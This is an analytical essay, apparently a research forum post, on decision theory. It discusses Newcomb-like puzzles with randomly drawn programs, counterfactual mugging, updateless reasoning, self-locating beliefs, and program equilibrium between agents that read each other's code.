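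In a *memoryless Cartesian environment*, each state shows the agent an observation, and the agent chooses an action based on that observation alone. The action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the final state has a utility. After an observation, the agent gives each state that could have produced it a probability proportional to the expected number of visits to that state. This rule is the self-indication assumption (SIA), and it uses the same count of runs as before.

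Taylor calls a policy *globally optimal* if it has the highest expected utility ex ante. A policy is *locally optimal* if every action it ever takes after an observation is the best one available, given these beliefs and assuming the agent follows the policy at every other point. The theorem is that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal.

To prove it, suppose the agent shifts a small amount of probability, ε, from one action to another after some observation. To a first approximation, the effect on expected utility ex ante is ε times a sum over the states with that observation. Each state contributes its expected number of visits multiplied by the advantage of the new action there. For the driver, the sum is

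1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p,

which is exactly the slope of the planning formula, 4p − 3p². The causal reasoner works with the same sum, divided by the total number of visits. If this reasoner preferred another action to one that the policy takes, a small shift towards it would therefore have raised the ex ante value, and the policy could not have been globally optimal.

The same relation holds for money when the predictor is 75 per cent accurate. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin, then simulating the player on tails or filling the box at random on heads. On average there is one real run and half a simulated run, so the player's probability of being simulated is one third. A causal reasoner calculates that one-boxing gains M/3 − 2K/3, about $332,667. Multiplying this by the 1.5 expected runs gives $499,000, the difference between the ex ante values of one-boxing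 ($750,000) and two-boxing ($251,000).

The converse of the theorem is false. In the coin example used to motivate UDT1.1, saying "$10" on both faces is locally optimal because changing only one answer would create a mismatch and earn nothing. Saying "$20" on both is still better. Taylor compares these cases to players who share a goal but are stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium, where neither can improve the result alone.

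This can happen even with a single observation. Suppose the driver's payoffs were 2 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 5 for continuing past both. A driver who always exits would see no reason to continue once, because they would then take the second exit and get 0. But always continuing is worth 5. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the policies that pass the test are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the planning problem, meaning those where no small change improves the expected utility to a first approximation. A larger change may still lead to a much better policy.

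A commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* used "locally optimal" differently from Taylor. The commenter meant the best action given what the agent has learned, and said that the globally optimal action need not be locally optimal. In Taylor's sense, a globally optimal policy is always locally optimal.

### Predictors that do not simply run the agent

The theorem applies when everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends. In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who chooses twice and forgets the first choice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates.

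If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can treat this as though Theodora ran three simulations of her each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6, although it isn't copying. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives probability 1/7 to being real. Her best policy, cooperating about 88 per cent of the time, passes the causal test, but so does her worst, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time.

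Some ways the world can depend on an agent's policy can't come from any fixed number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues define *generalised generalised thirding* for these cases. The agent weights each part of the world by how strongly that part's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and works out what its own action would translate into there. They prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes the causal test under this method if all the responses are differentiable, that is, if they vary smoothly with the policy.

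In the random draw, this means that the uncertainty argument doesn't escape the opposite-twin objection. Suppose the agent thinks it might also be any program whose output depends on its own. If it is an opposite, choosing one box makes Omega leave the box empty. Adding up the runs, with the earlier weights w₀, w₊ and w₋, gives

w₀M + w₊M − w₋M − w₀K,

the same formula as in the functional argument. If enough opposites depend on the agent, a causal reasoner who counts them should take both boxes. The simple odds from before apply only to an agent that considers just the runs of its own exact code.

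Cooper and colleagues also prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs work in every case. In their counterexample, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, abstaining 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best plan is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this plan knows the wine is safe, so it will want to drink if it thinks it might be the one holding the bottle. The method for smooth responses doesn't apply here because the demon's response jumps as soon as the probability of drinking rises above zero.

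A second limit concerns copies that can't randomise independently. In one example, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has already run a copy of the agent and put $3 in the box the copy didn't take, or in a random box if the copy took neither. An agent that can randomise separately from its copy should take each box half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. If the agent and its copy must do the same thing, the best plan is to take neither box. But a causal reasoner who expects the copy to take neither will want to pay for a box, because it has an even chance of holding $3.

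The argument for one box holds despite this limit, even though two runs of a deterministic program on the same input can't differ. This is because the winnings in the random draw are a sum. The sampled run adds M if it takes one box, and the player's run adds K if it takes both. Each run's contribution is the same whatever the other does, so a causal reasoner needs no assumption about the other run. The Programmer's game has this property too.

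### Does the random draw contradict the theorem?

*Lucky Omega Problem* notes that the random draw seems to violate Taylor's theorem. The Programmer's best policy is to defect on every input, yet a causal reasoner who receives "YES" and counts runs should cooperate. The paper suggests that the problem may not meet one of the theorem's assumptions, and leaves the matter for future research.

Taylor's setting assumes that the environment stays the same while the policy changes, and this assumption fails in the random draw. In Taylor's setting, the description of the environment fixes where the agent acts and what it observes there. If a state contains a copy of the agent, it contains one under every policy, and the copy follows whichever policy we are evaluating. In the random draw, Omega's message depends on whether the sampled program matches the one the programmer submitted. If the programmer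 submits a different program, a different draw contains the copy.

To see the difference in the pool of two programs, suppose the programmer submits p1, and compare two ways of switching to two boxes on equal input.

| | First draw (originally p1) | Second draw (p2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box on equal input | Copy takes one box: $1,000,000 | Not a copy: $1,000 | $500,500 |
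| The agent's policy changes, and its copy's policy with it | Copy takes both: $1,000 | Not a copy: $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The programmer submits p2 instead | No longer a copy: $1,001,000 | Now the copy: $1,000 | $501,000 |

Taylor's theorem compares the first two rows, where the first draw always contains a copy. One-boxing is globally optimal by that comparison, and the causal reasoner agrees. The programmer compares the first row with the third. The posts describe UDT as recommending the programmer's choice, so their "UDT policy" differs from the one in Taylor's theorem.

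We can also describe the programmer's choice as an environment of Taylor's kind, in which the agent acts only as the player's program and observes which program Omega drew. The sampled program is then part of the environment. Taking both boxes is globally optimal, and a causal reasoner who is certain of being the player agrees. But a program that receives only the message "equal" can't justify this certainty. If it is the sampled program, the same reasoning will lead it to conclude that it is the player and take both boxes, which leaves the player's box empty.

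## The case that these are two questions, one asked before updating and one after

The programmer and the running program might disagree only because they are answering different questions. Martín Soto, who also raised the opposite-twin objection, takes this view in his replies to both posts (*All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies*). Before the draw, the programmer averages over every program that Omega might pick. On equal input, the running program considers only the case in which Omega picked it. Soto isn't surprised that the two calculations give different answers, and doesn't think anything deeper decides which one an agent should use.

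### Which distribution to maximise over

In a reply to *Lucky Omega Problem*, Soto contrasts two statements about the Programmer:

- Given that the Agent sees "YES", the Programmer wants to submit an Agent that cooperates.
- Given no information about the draw, the Programmer wants to submit an Agent that would cooperate on seeing "YES".

Soto thinks the first claim is true and the second is false, and that the post confuses them. The remaining question is whether the Agent, after reading "YES", should still care about the draws that didn't happen.

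One reason to ignore those draws is that the Agent has only just come into existence, already knowing that the message is "YES". It could work out what it would have believed before the message, but it never held those beliefs. A reason to consider the draws is that the Programmer would have preferred an Agent that didn't update, and with a little more care would have written one. The Agent could correct that mistake by acting as if it had not updated.

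Soto prefers the updated answer because it seems more like maximising from the Agent's current position, and because the Programmer was free to submit a "dumb Defect-rock" instead. But Soto calls this "a subjective take based on vibes" and accepts that other decision theorists may have the opposite intuition, perhaps irreconcilably. The instruction to maximise doesn't specify which probability distribution to use. One could also maximise over a distribution in which unicorns exist and get a different answer again.

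The remark about the Defect-rock is the weaker of Soto's reasons. The Agent's only aim is the Programmer's utility, so it doesn't matter to the Agent whose fault its code is. The point that the Agent never held the earlier beliefs is more serious, because anyone who wants the Agent to act on those beliefs must explain why they have any authority.

### Counterfactual mugging

Soto classifies the random draw as a case of *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent with unchanged goals prefers one action before it learns something and a different action afterwards. The best-known example among decision theorists on LessWrong is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega is honest, predicts well and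 will never return. The agent first hears about all this after the coin has landed tails.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the game as a short program. The agent's balance starts at $100. On heads, the program asks the agent's code for its response to "heads", and subtracts $100 if the response is to pay. On tails, it predicts what the agent's code would have returned for "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that it would have paid. (Nesov has Omega ask for the money on tails, which makes no difference.)

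| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950 in expectation before the toss, but worse by $100 once the coin has landed heads. The agent's goals haven't changed, but it no longer counts the payoffs it would get if the coin landed tails.

Dai's calculation works even with an imperfect predictor, as long as the agent thinks that choosing to pay makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. An increase of just over one percentage point is enough, because the prize is a hundred times the payment and the two sides of the coin are equally likely.

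An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying Omega. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay. Paying would then be the better choice even after the coin had landed. But the agent in the puzzle had no chance to sign such a contract, so the question is whether it should behave as though it had.

A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but its simulation showed you refusing to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter argues that being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so paying can't raise the chance of getting the $10,000.

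A third gives a more familiar version. A company selling the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize calls at your house while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he wants his $100 back. People who replied thought you owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But some pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again, and Nesov's version excludes both motives.

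### What the news removes

In the mugging, a coin flip that doesn't depend on the agent's policy determines which branch occurs, so "the coin landed heads" describes the same event for an agent that pays and an agent that refuses. Learning that the coin landed heads removes the tails column from both rows of the table, and that column contained the payer's whole reward. A programmer who would otherwise write an agent that pays would write one that refuses if they saw the coin land heads before writing the code.

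Suppose the programmer in the random draw gets the same chance to look, with Omega announcing which program it has drawn before the programmer submits one. Whichever program it is, the contents of the box are already settled, and no submission does better than p2. Learning the result of the draw can't make the programmer prefer p1, so in this respect the random draw differs from the mugging.

The running program receives a different kind of information. "The program drawn is me" picks out one draw if p1 receives it and another if p2 does, so it doesn't remove the same column from both rows. Comparing p1 and p2 on the same input is therefore not an update of the programmer's comparison.

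This kind of news can also make independent things look connected. Suppose someone rolls two dice out of sight and truthfully says that they match. You can now infer what each die shows from the other. But neither influenced the other, and if you turned one over, the other would stay as it was. Soto says that once we condition on a = b, Omega is a perfect predictor. This is true in the same sense that each die perfectly predicts the other. To justify one-boxing, the agent also needs a reason to think that the sampled program's output would have changed along with its own. The functional argument's reason is that both runs use the same code. But the agent could already have applied that reasoning to the draw in question before it received any message.

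### Updating with the agent's identity held fixed

We can test Soto's diagnosis by changing only what the agent has learned. For the pool of two programs, we assume that the second program does the same thing whatever the agent does. The table shows how much the agent expects to gain from paying the mugger, or from taking one box on equal input. The "other computation" is Omega's prediction in the mugging and the sampled run of the agent's own code in the random draw.

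| If the agent acted differently, the other computation would | Paying, before the toss | Paying, after heads | One-boxing, before the message | One-boxing, after equal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | −$50 | −$100 | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| Change too | +$4,950 | −$100 | +$499,500 | +$999,000 |

Learning about the coin reverses the answer in the second row for the mugging, but neither row changes sign in the random draw. There, the message only removes a draw in which the agent's response to equal input made no difference, so it doubles the gain or loss. With a uniform pool of N programs, the message would multiply the gain or loss by N.

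So an agent that counts only exact copies of itself should take one box even before it updates. An agent that has updated but assumes the sampled program is fixed should still take both. Updating alone doesn't create the gap between the programmer and the running program.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent changes its mind without learning anything relevant. A CDT agent knows that someone will copy it and that it will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will choose to become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that opportunity and gets another after the copying, it will choose to remain a defector, because its changes no longer affect the copy. It has the same preferences both times, and it expected the copying. Only its view of what its choice affects has changed. Soares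 and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out "what would happen if" its *optimisation target*, and say that a CDT agent's target drifts.

The gap in the random draw is more like this than like the mugging, at least if only exact copies count. The programmer's choice affects one program, while the running program treats its choice as affecting two runs.

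Even in the mugging, learning how the coin landed reverses the answer only for an agent that is sure it isn't part of Omega's prediction. Suppose Omega predicts by running the agent's code on the input "heads". The agent then sees "heads" once whichever way the coin lands, so seeing it doesn't rule out tails. A causal reasoner that gives each possibility probability one half expects to gain half of $10,000 minus half of $100 by paying, or $4,950, the same as before the toss. This is why the anthropic approach in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* also recommends paying.

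### Where opposite twins restore the diagnosis

If the second program in the pool instead always does the opposite of what the agent does, the agent expects to lose $500 by one-boxing before it sees the message, because the loss if Omega draws the second program is slightly larger than the gain if it draws the agent. The message rules out that Omega drew the second program, so the agent then expects to gain $999,000 by one-boxing.

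This is the same kind of dynamic inconsistency as in the mugging. The news rules out the branch in which the agent would have given something up in exchange for its gain, just as news of heads rules out the branch in which the payer would have collected the prize. Soto points out in the reply to the first post that an agent can't shape itself to benefit when Omega draws the agent's program without also giving something up when Omega draws the twin.

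How much of Soto's diagnosis holds therefore depends on the twins. In a larger pool, updating reverses the answer only if the opposites that really depend on the agent are numerous enough to cancel almost all of its influence on the box.

Where that holds, Soto is right that the agent is choosing between two distributions. But the agent before updating is still in a different position from the programmer. It takes both boxes because its twin would undo the benefit of taking only one, whereas the programmer prefers p2 even in a pool with no twins.

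### Reasons to act on the prior, and the costs

Where updating does reverse the answer, the general argument for choosing policies in advance applies, because updating first gives up options that choosing in advance keeps. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the loss with a simpler version of retro blackmail, in which the researcher studies the AI's current code instead of an old copy. Once the virus is out, an agent that updates pays the $100 million because doing so averts a loss of at least $150 million, whereas an agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand.

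A CDT agent that foresaw the blackmail would pay to bind itself to refusing. An agent that acts on its prior would refuse without binding itself, so it would not need to pay.

The argument takes for granted that the prior is a good one, and a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how much depends on this. The commenter introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. Suppose that No-mega turns up with probability p, and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who did the sum got 9/29, or 0.31, after entering the $100 as $1,000.)

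One could respond that No-mega is very unlikely once Omega has appeared, but as another commenter noticed, that is an update, which the agent was supposed to avoid. If the agent uses the beliefs it had before it knew who would appear, it seems to rely on beliefs it knows are out of date. If it uses the beliefs it has after Omega's announcement, the coin has already landed and paying only loses money.

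The best answer in the thread is that a policy can respond differently to different circumstances. When the agent meets Omega, it should do what its past self would have bound it to do in that situation, and only a No-mega who cares about that response is relevant. For every such No-mega, there might equally well be a being who rewards the opposite response, so the two roughly cancel. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which strange beings are likely, and sensible people could disagree about it. Soto therefore describes the issue as a problem of choosing priors, which in Soto's view requires a kind of moral deliberation that isn't specific to decision theory.

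An updateless agent has trouble escaping a bad prior. Its policy can use evidence by specifying what to do after each possible series of observations, but its prior determines how much each series matters. If that prior gives no weight to the possibility that Omega's coin has two heads, no run of heads, however long, will stop the agent from paying. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior would never suspect the coin either, but it would keep its $100 each time. Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, thinks the advantages of not updating and of learning are fundamentally irreconcilable. Whenever an agent chooses not to update on something, it loses some assurance that it will learn to do well in the long run.

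It is also unclear how far back the prior should go. Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical statement and ask for the money if the statement is true. Asked about counterfactual mugging, Soto said the answer depended on how hard the statement was. Soto certainly wouldn't pay over 1 + 1 = 2, but probably would for a sufficiently complex statement, given some proof that Omega hadn't picked it to exploit the payer. This is because Soto identifies strongly with the self of a moment earlier, who didn't yet know whether the statement was true. That earlier self can't rewrite Soto's brain, so it has to trust Soto to cooperate or else put more resources into binding arrangements.

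This fits Soto's preference for updating in the random draw. A person who learns whether a statement is true was uncertain about it a moment ago. The Agent in *Lucky Omega Problem* was never uncertain about the message, so it has no earlier, uncertain self to stay consistent with. But its Programmer was uncertain, and the Agent cares only about the Programmer's utility. Someone who thinks this relationship is close enough will want the Agent to act on the Programmer's prior.

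The most practical problem arises when several agents act on their priors at once. For example, two drivers are heading towards each other on a narrow road. A driver who gives way gets 0. A driver who keeps going gets 10 if the other gives way, but both get −50 if neither does. Committing to keep going is worth 10q − 50(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other driver will give way, so it looks worthwhile if q is above five sixths. If both drivers start out 90 per cent confident that the other will give way, each expects to gain 4 by committing before learning more, so both commit and they crash.

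A driver who waits to see what the other does avoids the crash but is easy to exploit, because an opponent who foresees this will commit first. Neither waiting nor committing first is safe in general. The research project behind the two posts was studying this kind of commitment race.

Most of these drawbacks don't apply to the random draw itself. Omega isn't a rival who might commit first, and the problem specifies the probability of each draw, so nobody has to guess it. But the problem doesn't specify how the other programs depend on the agent. The agent has to form its own opinion about that part of the prior, which determines whether the twins cancel its influence.

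### Whether the precommitment answer is strange

The last commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* says that the universal precommitment answer is right and that they don't quite understand what is weird about it. They give no argument, but the comparison with the mugging provides one.

The posts describe two-boxing on equal input as harder to accept than anything else that universal precommitment recommends, including paying the mugger. Yet it should be easier to accept if we judge by whether another agent in the same position would have done better. An agent that pays the mugger knows that the coin landed heads and that a refuser in its place would be $100 better off. Its only consolation is what it would have won on tails. A two-boxer in the random draw needs no such consolation, because no other program would have won more in its place, whatever Omega drew.

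A defender of this answer can even accept Soto's preference for updated beliefs, provided that the update is about which program Omega drew.

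## Coincidence, copying and programs chosen in response

The defence of two-boxing is that no other program would have won more from the same draw. This relies on Omega drawing at random. If Omega had copied the player's program, a one-boxer would have won $1,000,000 where the two-boxer won $1,000, and the programmer would have reason for regret. So some matches between the two programs should matter to the programmer as well.

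*Lucky Omega Problem* ends with two possible lessons about which predictions matter to an agent. If the Agent should cooperate, then a prediction can matter even when it is accurate by accident. If the Agent should defect, then perhaps a prediction matters only when it and the agent's behaviour have a common cause. The post doesn't choose between these lessons, but we can find out which one suits the programmer by changing how the match comes about.

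### A predictor that sometimes copies

Suppose Omega copies the player's program with probability q and runs the copy on the same input. Otherwise it draws a program uniformly from the pool of N programs, as before. The programmer again chooses between p1 and p2.

When Omega copies, p1 wins M and p2 wins K, so p1 leads by M − K. When Omega draws at random, p1 trails by K/N on average, as the earlier proof showed. So p1 is the better program if

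q(M − K) > (1 − q)K/N.

With these prizes, q has to exceed 1/(999N + 1). This threshold is about 0.05 per cent for a pool of two programs and about one in a billion for a pool of a million.

| Programs in the pool | Chance that Omega copies | Chance of equal input | Expected lead of p1 over p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | −$500 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 50.05% | $499.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | −$0.001 |
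| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1001% | $999.00 |

In the first row the programs match half the time, and the programmer should still submit p2. In the last row they match about once in a thousand games, and the programmer should submit p1. The frequency of matches is a poor guide because you can't tell from it whether Omega would have run a different program if the programmer had submitted a different one. Omega would have done so if it copied the programmer's program, but not if it drew one at random.

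### A match as evidence of copying

The player's program is certain to get equal input if Omega copied it, and has a 1/N chance of getting it if Omega drew at random. Once it has received equal input, the odds that Omega copied it are therefore

qN/(1 − q) to 1.

With a million programs and q = 0.001, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. A program that started out almost sure that Omega draws at random should end up almost sure that Omega copied it. (It doesn't matter that the program might be the sampled run. If it knows that its programmer submitted it, both runs on equal input happen together, whether Omega copied or was lucky.)

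Let h be the probability, given that the program has received equal input, that the match is due to copying. Suppose the program, like its programmer, treats the contents of the box as fixed if the match is a coincidence, but assumes that a deliberate copy would have changed along with it. Taking one box then gains M − K with probability h and loses K with probability 1 − h, so the expected gain over taking both is hM − K. The program should therefore take one box if h is greater than K/M, or one in a thousand.

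Substituting the odds for h turns this condition into the programmer's inequality. The program therefore agrees with the programmer for every q and N, even though only the program has updated on the message. An FDT agent that counts only exact copies would take one box for any q, so it disagrees with them only when h is below one in a thousand.

It is hard to keep h that low in the pool that *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes, because N is so large that the program would need to have started with a probability of copying far below 1/N. Nobody should be that sure of anything, least of all a stranger's account of how a game works. A program that received equal input in such a game should conclude that the draw was a sham and take one box, and its programmer should want it to. The post avoids this by stipulating that the draw is random and independent of b, and the puzzle works only if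 the program treats that as certain.

*Lucky Omega Problem* has a better safeguard, because its Agent cares only about what happens in the problem its code describes. A game in which Omega copies programs is a different problem, so the Agent can ignore it. The post remarks that Omega seems to have been "incredibly lucky", and an Agent with this utility function has no reason to look for another explanation.

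The Programmer can't dismiss copying so easily, because the Programmer gets the payoff however Omega selects programs. With M = 2 and K = 1, a program that cooperates on "YES" is the better submission if a match is more likely to come from copying than from luck. A Programmer with even a slight doubt about Omega would therefore do better to leave the safeguard out.

The bias towards short programs makes a lucky match less surprising, but probably not by enough to solve the problem. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, a program of 1,000 bits has a probability of roughly 10^−301. If the prior probability of copying is any higher than that, copying is a more likely explanation for the match than luck.

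The pool of two programs does not have this problem. A match occurs by chance half the time, so it is only weak evidence of copying. If the program starts with a probability of copying, q, of 0.0001, equal input raises it only to about 0.0002. The running program can then reasonably be nearly certain that the match was luck, and the programmer should still submit p2. This is a second reason to prefer the small pool, besides the size of the sums involved.

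### Where the common cause has to be

The programmer's arithmetic supports the second lesson over the first, since it shows that copying matters and coincidence doesn't. But "a common cause" is too loose a description of what the programmer needs.

If the programmer found p1 in a textbook and Omega gets its program from another copy, the match has a common cause, which is whatever made the textbook's author print p1. The programmer can still submit p2 without altering Omega's copy, and will then win $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But if readers are going to submit whatever the book contains, an author who wants them to be rich should print p1.

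So a common cause gives someone a reason to prefer one-boxing only if their decision comes before that cause. The textbook's author decides before the two copies diverge, and the programmer decides afterwards. Likewise, of the two people who could rewrite a player, one could do so before someone copied it and the other only afterwards.

Real AI systems may often have common causes of this kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe two ways agents come to resemble each other. They may share a creation process, as instances of one base model do, or they may separately arrive at similar solutions to a similar task. The developer of a base model is in the position of the textbook's author, while someone who only deploys one instance is closer to the programmer.

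The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' paper predict their own actions together with everything else in their world. They treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they cooperate with an identical copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent whose initial beliefs favour simple worlds will always expect some connection between its own policy and its environment, because a world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than a world with two unrelated ones.

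This gives an agent that doesn't know how Omega picks programs a reason to start with q above zero. The programmer still has no reason from this to care about a match known to be luck, since a random draw involves neither a shared creation process nor two designers reaching the same solution. The agents would probably cooperate after a lucky match anyway, because they reason evidentially and each agent's choice is excellent evidence of what its exact copy will do, however the match came about.

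### Programs that read each other

Game theorists were studying players with identical source code decades before the forum posts. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code before choosing whether to cooperate. The payoffs match those in *Lucky Omega Problem*, except that both sides collect. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

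Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a note, Howard credits R. P. McAfee with reaching the same result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) later named the general idea. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

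MIRROR has to recognise its own text, which is difficult because a program can't contain a complete copy of its text plus anything else. Howard solves this by writing the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text has exactly this form, using the quoted part for comparison. Howard includes a short BASIC program that does this.

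Two players who both submit MIRROR are in equilibrium. Each program detects that the other is identical and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's MIRROR detects the difference and defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching.

In the Programmer's game, the same rule means cooperating on "YES" and defecting on "NO". By the earlier proof, always defecting dominates this rule. A program that always defects earns the Programmer 3 instead of 2 if Omega draws the program that follows the rule, and the same amount otherwise.

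The two proofs differ in what the other program does when a player switches programs. In Howard's game, the other MIRROR reads the new program and defects. In the Programmer's game, the sampled program receives "YES" whatever program it faces, so it still cooperates.

This makes the false message more important than the random draw. Suppose Omega draws at random but truthfully tells the sampled program whether it matches the player's program. In the box game with a pool of two, the results are as follows.

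| Player's program | Omega draws p1 | Omega draws p2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | p1 learns that the programs match and takes one box: $1,000,000 | p2 takes both: $1,000 | $500,500 |
| p2 | p1 learns that they differ and takes both: $1,000 | p2 takes both: $1,000 | $1,000 |

Now the programmer should submit p1, whose expected payoff is $499,500 higher. In a pool of N programs, the difference is (M − K)/N, the same amount that an agent counting only its exact copy expects to gain by one-boxing in the original game. The two programs' code still matches only by luck, but the sampled program's *output* now depends on what the programmer submits, which is enough to favor p1. The second lesson in *Lucky Omega Problem* is therefore right to require a causal connection between the programmer's decision and the prediction, but that connection need not explain why the programs match.

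Howard's tournament has both features, since the organiser deliberately enters several copies of each program and every program reads its opponents' code. If five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect all play each other once, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9. If one MIRROR's owner had submitted a defector instead, that entry would have scored 9, because the other four MIRRORs would have defected against it. If the organiser had told those four that every opponent was identical to them, the new defector would have scored 17.

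### Cooperation without identical code

Howard noticed a practical weakness in MIRROR. Adding a few spaces to the code produces a program that follows the same rule but defects against the original. In *49*, a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two players have the same idea but defect against each other. To cooperate, they would have had to agree on the exact text beforehand.

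Programs can't always be compared by what they do instead of how they are written, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium*. Simulating the opponent also fails in its simplest form, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this problem with a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the answer, but has a small chance of cooperating without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

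In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate. Löb's theorem, which earlier led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, then implies that such a proof exists, so both copies cooperate. Two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

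FairBot also cooperates with a program that would have cooperated regardless. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues add a second requirement. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

No sampled program in the Programmer's game could meet both of PrudentBot's requirements. Each one receives "YES" whatever program the Programmer submits, so if it cooperates with PrudentBot, it would also have cooperated with a constant defector. PrudentBot's test therefore leads to defection when applied to the sampled program's actual behaviour in this game. The Programmer also prefers defection, for much the same reason, because any cooperation would have happened anyway. If Omega told the sampled program the truth, a MIRROR playing another MIRROR would meet both requirements.

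### When the filling does not depend on the agent

Agents that follow FDT or UDT also refuse to pay for something they would have had anyway, even though they take one box in Newcomb's problem. One defender of these theories illustrates this with a parable about Omicron, Omega's little sister. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and offers the agent either or both, explaining that she has already decided whether to fill the first. The agent takes both. This astonishes a CDT agent who is watching and has heard that such agents take one box. They do so only when the box's contents depend on what they choose, and Omicron's decision did not depend on that.

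An agent of this sort likewise defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, if nothing else depends on how it treats the rock. It might cooperate with the rock if other players would respond to how it treats rocks. Suppose a tenth of its opponents are such rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the Programmer's payoffs, cooperating with everyone earns 2 on average. Defecting against the rocks earns 3 from a tenth of the games and at most 1 from the others, or at most 1.2 on average, so the agent cooperates with the rocks.

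The random draw is a harder case than either of these because the programmer and the running program disagree about whether Omega's filling the box depends on the agent. To the programmer, Omega is like Omicron, who sometimes fills the box, regardless of the player. The running program has learned that its own code determined whether the box was filled, and an FDT agent counts that as dependence. The Omicron case can't settle the dispute because nobody in it ran the agent's code.

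The dependence is explicit in an experiment by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026). In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they built a learning agent on infra-Bayesianism, a framework Kosoy helped develop. When such an agent can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, it picks the policy with the best worst case. One test was a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one.

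In this test the agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and the predictor reads p directly. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

This amounts to copying the agent's policy with probability 2α − 1 and tossing a coin otherwise. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its expected reward is $10 times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus $1 times 1 − p for the transparent box. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the reward by 20α − 11 dollars. One-boxing is therefore best when accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below, while at exactly 0.55 every p is equally good. Averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

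The agent knew the payoffs, the accuracy and how the predictor would respond to its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that Aryal and colleagues' program correctly maximises a formula in which the prediction depends on p. The programmer and the FDT agent disagree about whether p belongs in the formula when Omega draws at random, and the result can't settle that. On the programmer's account, the prediction doesn't vary with p. The same is true in the experiment when accuracy is 0.5, and the agent then takes both boxes.

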